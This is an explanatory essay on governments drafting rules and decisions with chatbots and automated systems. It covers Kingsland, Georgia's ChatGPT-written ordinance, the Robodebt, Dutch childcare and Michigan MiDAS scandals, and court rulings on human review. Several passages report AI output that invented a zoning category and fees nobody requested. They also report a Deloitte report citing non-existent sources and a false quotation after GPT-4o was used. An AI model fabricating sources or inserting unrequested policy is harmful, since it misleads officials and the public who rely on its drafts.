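The fullest record of a government writing rules with a chatbot comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Lee Spell has managed the city since 2014 and often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a communications officer. In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that had helped to produce laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a few sent screenshots. Spell sent his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer described the sessions in November 2026.

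In December 2025, after hearing talk of a possible data centre, Spell found rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble and the standards for water, noise and generator testing. Before the council voted in March 2026, a member praised the work and added, "I don't know who put it together". The council passed the ordinance 3–0, with one member absent.

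Eleven days later a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The plan alarmed residents, and the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off. In April Spell met Emily Floore, a local environmentalist, and learned at the meeting that the city had not held a public hearing on the ordinance. Georgia law requires one before a zoning decision. Later that day, while writing Floore a follow-up email, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

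By May the city was publicly reconsidering the ordinance. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* quotes a notice in which the city manager apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The notice also said that the city needed to do more work on how the ordinance fitted its zoning regulations. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell recommended a moratorium on data centres. Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the council eventually rescinded the ordinance.

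Spell argues that people stayed in charge. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*, reports him as saying that he and his staff review every ordinance, that AI does not run the city, and that the city uses ChatGPT's output unchanged if it meets the city's needs. He told Transformer that handing over grunt work let him get out and help manage construction projects. He also maintains that the data centre ordinance may not have needed a hearing. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) points out that Kingsland had no documented AI policy, so no rule seems to have barred him from using ChatGPT.

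Part of this defence is convincing. A good draft is still good if nobody changes it, and the elected council voted on the text in public. But Spell's claim about review is hard to reconcile with some of his ChatGPT sessions. In October 2025 he asked the chatbot for an ordinance to stop contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply. It offered to turn its first draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff and customers. Spell answered "yes" each time. The session took about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

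### Which faults came from the chatbot

The missing hearing can't be blamed on ChatGPT's text, because officials have always been able to overlook a step like this. In November 2025, commissioners in Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded their own data centre rules because the county had not advertised them far enough in advance. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025), which mentions no chatbot, explains that localities have to announce a zoning hearing in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead. A lawyer drafting Kingsland's ordinance might have reminded Spell about the hearing, so the chatbot may have contributed by making it easier to do without a lawyer. This is speculation, and a small city might not have used a lawyer anyway.

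The draft itself also had faults. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the ordinance restricted large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. ChatGPT may have invented the zone or carried it over from the DeKalb text. A person adapting another county's rules could make the same mistake, and anyone who compared the draft with Kingsland's zoning code should have caught it.

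The ordinance also let the city manager waive its requirement that data centres recycle their cooling water. A waiver can be sensible, since nobody can foresee the conditions at every site. If Spell asked ChatGPT for the waiver, he used it to write down a policy he wanted, but if ChatGPT added the waiver unprompted, the council gave the city manager a new power that no person had proposed.

The water package's $25 annual registration fee is a clearer example of a chatbot filling a gap. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh it should have been a one-time charge. Downing reports that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees. In a different case, Hsieh asked what some terms in a resolution referred to, and Spell replied, according to Guillaud, that one would have to ask GPT.

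That answer is more worrying than the imaginary zone, which a careful reader could have corrected. If a resident asks why a fee is $25 a year, someone at the city should be able to say what it pays for. ChatGPT would supply a reason now, perhaps a good one, but it wouldn't be the reason the council had when it voted. Under *Chenery*, a federal agency could not defend its decision with a reason supplied afterward.

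*Chenery* doesn't apply to Kingsland's council, however. American courts generally don't require legislators to explain their votes, and will usually uphold an ordinary law if they can think of a plausible reason for it. The ordinance was therefore legally vulnerable mainly because of the hearing. Whether the council had its own reasons was a question for voters, who could hardly raise it in March because nobody had told the council or the public that a chatbot wrote the text.

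Kingsland may be unusual mainly in how much it disclosed. Porto Alegre in Brazil passed one of the first known AI-written ordinances in 2023, and Transformer notes that few officials have volunteered that AI helped write their laws. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that earlier records requests to cities in Washington State turned up mostly mundane tasks, such as fixing spreadsheets and softening emails. Those logs show that a city can use chatbots heavily without letting them set policy.

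Guessing from the text alone whether a model drafted it cannot replace records of how it was drafted. In September 2026 a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, used detection software to accuse colleagues of drafting four agenda items wholly or partly with AI. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that one of them, Marvin Arrington Jr., replied that this "mistakes a software-generated probability for proof". He was right that the software's result was not proof, and the dispute also drew attention away from what the proposals would do.

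### Whether officials can skip the writing and still do the thinking

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks the trouble begins before anyone makes a mistake, because "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Judges sometimes see the flaw in a ruling they had settled on only when they try to set out the reasons, and they say that such a ruling won't "write". In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that an official with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write. She finds that regulators have a stronger duty than judges or legislators to put their reasons in writing.

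Editing is not enough for her, because a busy official is tempted to accept a draft's framing. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with slanted writing assistants gives this some support, although a lawyer who has worked on mortgage rules for a decade should be harder to sway than someone writing a short post about social media.

One reply is that officials relied on other people's drafts long before language models, including drafts from outside their own staff. State legislators introduce bills copied from the model laws of groups such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative legislators and companies. Lobbyists also suggest wording. Opponents of a data centre project in Coweta County, also in Georgia, say that industry lobbying weakened the proposed planning rules, according to Donnelly's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public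 Backlash*. Spell himself started from another county's proposal, which he could have copied without a language model.

Dooling has an answer to most of these objections. She doesn't expect cabinet secretaries to write rules themselves, because a rule is the work of the whole agency and its staff can think on its behalf. She objects to drafts by lobbyists and contractors for the same reason she objects to drafts by machines. In her view, the long history of borrowed texts shows that governments have often neglected their duty, and it doesn't excuse them for using models to neglect it more easily.

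Borrowed texts also have both drawbacks and advantages compared with a model's. A lobbyist may plant a loophole on purpose, while a chatbot that nobody has steered has no motive to. But officials know whom the lobbyist works for, so they can read the draft with suspicion. They can also ask why a clause is there, and somebody knows, even if the answer they give is misleading. DeKalb's planners presumably had reasons for their noise limits, and Spell could have telephoned them to ask, but nobody could have explained the registration fee.

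Her argument is less convincing when the officials have already done the thinking. Suppose the consumer bureau's staff spend three months comparing ways to change the loan-officer rule, write a memo recording what they chose and why, and then have a model turn the memo into a preamble. Writing the preamble themselves might have revealed a problem, but the reasons in it are still theirs, and the dated memo would prove it. If the model instead writes the preamble on the first day and staff spend three months polishing it, they may never consider the alternatives the model left out.

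Silver would let AI do much of the work on comment summaries and fixed-template reports, but thinks it can't replace the arguments between an agency's staff, its leaders and the businesses and groups that a rule affects. *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026) similarly accepts that models can draft ordinances but treats judgment as a duty that city lawyers can't delegate.

Critics of the rulemaking process doubt that officials think very hard now. Some scholars argue that agencies become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it, and then write thousands of words to defend it. Aida considers this unproven. Courts have had to develop a test for whether a final rule differs too much from the proposal, which suggests that agencies do sometimes change their minds. If the critics are right, a model that writes the defence would replace less thought than Dooling supposes. Aida adds that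 the model could also preserve the process they dislike, because an agency that can answer every comment in an afternoon would struggle to justify a simpler procedure.

An agency could test how much its rule writers' thinking depends on writing the explanation themselves. It might give three groups of 20 rule writers the same evidence and ask them to prepare the repeal of the loan-officer provision. One group would write the explanation from scratch, another would edit a model's draft, and the third would edit a contractor's draft. Neither draft would mention the stricter statute. If 14 of those writing from scratch noticed the statute but only five in each editing group did, Dooling would be right about drafts written by others in general. If only the group editing the model's draft did worse, the problem would be specific to model drafts. If about 14 noticed in every group, the agency could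 reasonably let a model write the first draft, at least for rules that its staff already know well.

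## Who answered when automated government decisions went wrong

Governments had to account for failed automated decisions well before officials began drafting with chatbots. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and courts, auditors and inquiries spent years establishing who was responsible. None of the systems wrote prose, and people made many of the most damaging choices.

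### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers also report earnings to the tax office, but often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years. Each year, officials picked out the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, asked the employer for more precise details. The department could demand repayment only after these checks.

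In 2015 the department began replacing this process with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, later investigated it. According to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income, unless the person went online and showed otherwise.

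Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software averages the wages over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights. The student owes nothing but receives a demand for $2,600, perhaps plus a 10% penalty.

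The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which was feasible only if staff were barely involved. Its employees left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated these debts and notified people.

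Averaging alone could not prove a debt in law, whether a computer or a clerk with a calculator did the sums. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials briefed two ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the proposal.

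Robodebt doesn't quite fit Bovens and Zouridis's theory, in which designers fill gaps that the law has left open. The law never permitted averaging income without other evidence, so nobody had the discretion to choose it. The scheme instead removed the compliance officers' work of finding out what someone had earned.

### How Robodebt lasted four years

By January 2017 the press was reporting many plainly wrong debts, but ministers defended the scheme. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Officials had given the Ombudsman a misleading account of the earlier legal advice.

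People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because averaging did not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging other recipients' income, which was easier because the tribunal's decisions were not published. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but the firm never finalised the advice and the departments didn't act on it. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

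The government gave way that November, after its own Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. It settled another case, *Amato*, in which the court made a declaration to the same effect. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had by then unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

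### Who answered for Robodebt

The state was the first to pay. It promised to refund the money and cancel the debts, and in November 2020 it settled a class action for a further $112 million without admitting liability. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

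Then the Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The claimants used the new evidence to reopen their settlement, alleging that five senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved up to $548.5 million more. Because the parties settled, no court had to decide what each official had known. Beach expected that this would have been the main dispute at a trial, and that it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable for its officials' conduct.

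The Australian Public Service Commission reports that an inquiry into 16 current and former officials found that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The Royal Commission had referred only current employees, because only they could be sanctioned, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*. Agency heads and a minister referred the others. Officials who had already left could therefore receive an adverse finding but no penalty.

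According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 on six people: five bureaucrats and Scott Morrison, who had taken the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two whose conduct it found corrupt. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case went to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence, and key admissions made during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

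The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the warning about legislation had disappeared within weeks. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the later corruption inquiry cleared him and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, but they leave his responsibility for the scheme a largely political matter. The Australian Government, by then under a different party, said the former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility".

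Robodebt's officials eventually had to explain themselves, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and some faced consequences. The corruption findings came eleven years after the first briefing. Much of that accountability depended on documents that officials had written before anyone was investigating them, such as the lawyers' 2014 advice and the ministerial briefing that Morrison signed.

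### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get most of the cost back from the tax authority, which pays an advance and settles the exact amount later. For years the authority took an all-or-nothing approach to errors. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid the last €200 of their own contribution might have to return all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

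The law was harsh, but less rigid than the authority maintained. For years the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld the all-or-nothing reading. In October 2019 it ruled instead that officials could reduce the allowance in proportion to what a parent had failed to prove. Under this later reading, officials had always had discretion, but they had not used it, partly because the court had previously ruled that they had none.

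Part of the damage came from a risk model used from 2013 to score applications. Officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this selection, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that officials who received a high-scoring file were not told what had raised the score. They were supposed to judge the file for themselves, but they began with an unexplained suspicion about the parent.

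But people acting without the risk model's help caused some of the worst harm. A fraud team targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers before investigating each family. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such operation, which affected 232 families in 2014, called the treatment disproportionately harsh. An office with no computers could have done the same, given the same policy and enough staff. The risk model is more relevant to explaining which other parents came under scrutiny.

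The families' lawyer, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure after the Ombudsman's report. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had written in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only during the parliamentary hearings of 2020. That December the committee that held the hearings published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The committee found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

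An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. The junior finance minister resigned in 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority because the state has immunity from prosecution and they saw no sign that individual officials had committed the suspected crimes.

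### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that searched benefit claims for fraud. Under state law, a claimant commits fraud only by misleading the agency intentionally. Staff had previously judged claimants' intent, but MiDAS determined it by default. When a claimant's record conflicted with an employer's, the system sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. A claimant who didn't reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud before anyone had looked at the case.

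Some of the conflicts were artificial because MiDAS, like Robodebt, could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Someone who had worked for one month and then claimed benefits would seem to have hidden income. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the agency collected by seizing tax refunds and wages. Magesh and colleagues report that more than 20,000 claimants were falsely accused, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

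Claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit exposed the errors, and the state's auditor general criticised the agency in 2016. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. According to broader state figures that *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2018, 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

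The second figure matters most for an office that relies on human review. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff contributed. But if the gap is a roughly accurate measure, having a person involved removed many errors but still left thousands of people wrongly accused of fraud.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, and its director lost the job in early 2017. Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million. As in Australia, getting money from the government was far easier than holding an individual responsible for the failure.

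### An assurance report with invented sources

The closest of these cases to language-model drafting is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department for about $440,000. It examined a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also included a false quotation from the judge in *Amato*, the Robodebt case.

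Deloitte issued a corrected version that October. It disclosed that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Point, puts the refund at $98,000, a little over a fifth of the price. The *Australian Financial Review* reported in December 2025 that a Deloitte partner was leaving over the affair.

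The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That is possible, because consultants can reach a sound conclusion about a computer system and then cite it badly. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. If he is right, the authors looked for evidence after writing the conclusion. A report with correct references could have the same problem without drawing any complaints.

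Accountability came fairly quickly in this case, within about three months of publication, and mostly followed the contract. Deloitte had sold the report under its own name, so it could not easily blame GPT-4o. The department had accepted and published the report, but the refund put responsibility for the failure on Deloitte. Someone at the department could have found the invented quotation by opening the judgment. The earlier experiments with checkers suggest that reviewers catch this kind of error when they look, but apparently nobody looked before publication.

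The Point also describes a case in Tasmania where officials used a model's output to support their own judgment. The state's treasury had questioned how many jobs a proposed luxury hotel would create, but the premier's department and the planning office deemed the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot. A reader can't look up that claim as they could an invented book. It is unclear how Copilot's output could have shown that the numbers were reasonable, but officials can still say that they checked if the hotel employs half as many people as promised.

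### Many hands and the person who signs

Many officials shape a government decision in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. He was unhappy with the usual solutions. A minister who takes the blame for everything may be answering for things they couldn't have known about, and may treat the apology as a ritual. If the whole organisation is to blame, nobody in particular has to change. Thompson thought each person should answer for their own contribution, taking into account what they knew or should have known and whether they had a real choice.

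In 2021 Robodebt looked like a case of many hands, at least partly because evidence was lacking. It looks less like one now that investigators with access to the documents have established who misled whom. The Dutch scandal fits the description better. The tax authority could point to the statute and the court, the court could point to the statute, and parliament could complain that ministers had withheld information from it. Each excuse was partly true. The ministers' collective resignation did little to distinguish one minister's part from another's.

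Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel's light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on the panel.

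Few front-line staff became crumple zones in the three benefit scandals, often because Robodebt's online phase and MiDAS's automatic findings had removed the decisions they could have been blamed for. The burden fell on the public instead. People who confirmed the annual income figure in Robodebt's letters, because it was correct, unwittingly supplied the basis for a debt. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. Elish was writing about operators, but a claimant who ticks a box without knowing how the system will use the answer is in a similar position.

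### What changes when an official signs every letter

A drafting tool returns the decision to front-line staff, at least formally, so they can be blamed for it. For example, the template change at the hardship fund put missing documents at the top of each draft and led to 240 extra refusals, all signed by caseworkers. If a newspaper finds out, the city could easily discipline the caseworkers. That would be unfair if they had three minutes per letter and nobody had told them about the new template.

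Sometimes the official who signed is at fault. A caseworker who approves a letter with the wrong tenant's name on it is responsible for the mistake, because they could see the name and correct it. It is harder to blame them for missing a doctor's note that the retrieval step never found if their manager had told them to rely on the summary. If the manager had instead told them to read the file and given them time to do it, the caseworker is more to blame. A signature is therefore weak evidence of fault until someone has checked what the official could see and change, and how long they had.

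The same 240 refusals could also become a problem of many hands. The technician moved the list because the communications team wanted tidier letters. The vendor supplied a template that allowed it, the head of the unit approved the update along with ten others, and the caseworkers accepted the drafts. None of them chose to refuse more tenants. A version history with names and dates would show each person's part, much as the 2014 advice and the 2015 briefing did for Robodebt. The city would still owe the tenants a correction even if the history showed, as it might, that nobody did anything very bad.

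Some features of the older scandals should be less likely when a language model drafts letters for staff to sign. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notifications a week, which an office can't easily match if its staff must open and sign each letter. A caseworker who has signed thirty strange refusals may also start to question them. But the Michigan figures are a reason not to expect too much from this, and the Dutch officials who examined flagged files were also exercising some judgment. Human involvement made those systems slower and sometimes more accurate, but it did not make them safe.

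Drafting tools may be worse than Robodebt in other ways. Robodebt's debt notices didn't explain the sum, and many recipients could tell at once that something was wrong. A drafting tool's refusal comes with fluent reasons that mention the tenant by name, and the tenant may well believe them. Robodebt also depended on one rule, which a court could declare inadequate for everybody. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until a person changed them. A tendency a model picked up in training might affect only one refusal in twenty and disappear with the next version. Each refused tenant would have a plausible letter, and a tribunal hearing a single appeal would not see the pattern.

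Even a tribunal that saw the fault might not be able to stop it. Robodebt's managers lost individual cases, corrected those decisions and kept applying the rule. The hardship fund could do the same without any bad intent if a tenant won on appeal and the caseworker paid the rent, but nobody told the person who maintains the system prompt.

The scandals also bear on the worry that institutions will lose the officials who resist. Australia and the Netherlands still had such officials, and lawyers in both countries warned their superiors in writing, but the schemes continued. Having human staff was evidently not enough to stop an unlawful policy that senior people wanted. But the lawyers' memos survived, and years later they helped investigators show what those in charge had known. A drafting model could have written a similar warning if asked. Bill Browne notes in The Point that even an early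 version of ChatGPT can spot the flaw in Robodebt. Lawyers had already told Australian officials about that flaw in 2014, without needing to be asked.

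## Whether law and required human review can keep decisions with officials

Governments often respond to failures like these by requiring a person to make the decision, or at least to check what a system produces. How much this protects people depends partly on what the law counts as making a decision. An Australian court had to rule on whether an official had made a decision by sending a letter he or she had never read.

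### A tax letter that nobody had read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it has discretion to do. An officer discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into one of the office's templates, and a computer composed the letter. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

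The officer later testified that he had made no decision about the interest and couldn't explain how the sentence about it had got into the letter. He had only meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. In 2016 the office cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it and that the office could not decide again.

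In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia read the letter much as Pintarich had, but two ruled against him. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in a final act. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so they found that there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

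Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but wrote that this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since agencies already used computers to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who signs a dictated letter without checking it and so misses a mistake. If an agency could disown such letters, neither taxpayers nor their banks would know which ones to trust.

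The disagreement affects whether people can rely on letters written with drafting tools. Suppose the head of the hardship unit signs, without reading it, a drafted letter granting a tenant three months' rent. Under the majority's reasoning, the city might later claim that nobody had decided anything and ask for the money back, so the tenant would bear the loss because the official hadn't read the letter. Kerr's reasoning would let the tenant rely on it.

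If the city refused the tenant, the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* could help the tenant, because the city would still owe them a decision. But the tenant would have to prove that nobody had thought about the case. That was easy in *Pintarich*, where the tax office itself wanted to prove it, but a city defending a refusal would want to prove that someone had thought about the case.

Neither approach does much about ordinary rubber-stamping. An official who glances at a recommendation to refuse and agrees has gone through a short mental process. The majority considered whether anyone had reached a conclusion, and other legal rules govern how an official may reach it.

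### Delegating a decision and fettering it

Under the rule against unauthorised delegation, an official who is given a power by law can't hand it to somebody else unless the law allows it. Many statutes do allow it, and since the English *Carltona* case of 1943, courts have accepted that civil servants can act in a minister's name. An Australian statute lets a computer program make some decisions about business names on an agency's behalf. Officials may also get help gathering facts and writing drafts. If no statute lets the hardship fund's software decide, the question is whether the person who signed used the draft as help in deciding or signed it without making the decision themselves.

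Some laws require an official to consider particular material personally. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that a group of First Nations women regarded as sacred. A minister had to consider representations before deciding whether to protect the land, and he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view of them. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering someone else's view.

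In a later case, *Carrascalao*, another minister had more than 700 pages of material on two people whose visas he was cancelling. The court found that he had spent at most 43 minutes on it, which was not enough. The ruling could help people challenge a letter drafted by a language model, because the drafting tool may log how long the official had the file open. But Pasquale thinks requiring a minister to read every page would be too strict. He would require careful attention to the core arguments. If there are too many cases for that, he would require either more ministers or a law that spreads the duty among more people.

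Pasquale applies this to Nevada, which planned to have a Google model draft rulings on unemployment appeals and hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee signs the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could help the department find the tool's mistakes, but they also give a busy referee a reason to agree. The stakes are high because a reviewing court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on the facts.

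He rejects the comparison between a model and a human clerk for two reasons. The first, that a model only predicts the next token and has no experience of the world or of hardship, is debatable and matters less as models' legal analysis improves. He argues more convincingly that if the law requires an official to consider something personally, a summary isn't enough, whether a person or a model wrote it. Even an excellent summary by a clerk would not have made the minister's decision in *Tickner* lawful.

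But the duty in *Tickner* came from the wording of one statute, and a by-law on rent is unlikely to require the head of the unit to read each file personally. The head can probably rely on a caseworker who has read it. If the caseworker has read only the model's summary, the city would have to argue that it considered the tenant's circumstances even though nobody there had read the full file.

The rule against fettering bars officials who have discretion from treating the answer as fixed. In the 1970 English case *Lavender*, the housing minister refused to let a company dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court struck down the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, and he had in effect let a colleague make it.

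An office may still have a policy if its officials are willing to hear reasons for an exception. The hardship unit could tell its caseworkers that a missing document usually counts towards refusal. But if that policy is a line in a system prompt they have never seen, they cannot knowingly make an exception to it. A court could reasonably call that fettering even if every caseworker felt free to disagree with the drafts. Pasquale, citing the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, notes that people in Britain and Australia may be able to use this doctrine against officials who rely too heavily on technology, but that American law has no equivalent. American courts look instead at the agency's explanation, which a model can write.

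In the speech *Opening Remarks*, Gordon (2026), a judge of Australia's High Court, suggests that any public body using AI should begin by asking what task the statute sets, who performs it and who is legally responsible for the result. At the hardship fund, it is clear who is legally responsible, but the city would have trouble saying who performs the task.

### When a score counts as the decision

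Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities have long advised that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside this article, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result. An official's signature on a letter may therefore not be enough. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice went further.

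The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also maintained that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

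Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the people involved at the banks made no difference because they followed the scores almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, notes that the result depends on that factual finding. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another.

A drafted outcome could qualify by the same reasoning. The hardship tool evaluates a tenant's health and finances, which are both in the GDPR's definition of profiling, and produces a recommendation with serious effects. If caseworkers followed nearly every recommendation to refuse, a court could find that the tool had made the decision. The gap that worried the court might also exist here if a vendor wrote the system prompt and the city has never seen it. The argument is weaker if the city configured the tool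 itself, because the city would answer for both the draft and the letter.

Reliance would be hard to measure, since caseworkers who rarely change a draft may simply agree with it. The court in SCHUFA didn't ask whether the banks would have refused the same people without a score. If agreement alone were enough, an accurate tool could count as the decision-maker even if caseworkers checked its drafts carefully. A court could avoid this by asking for evidence from cases that caseworkers had decided before seeing a draft.

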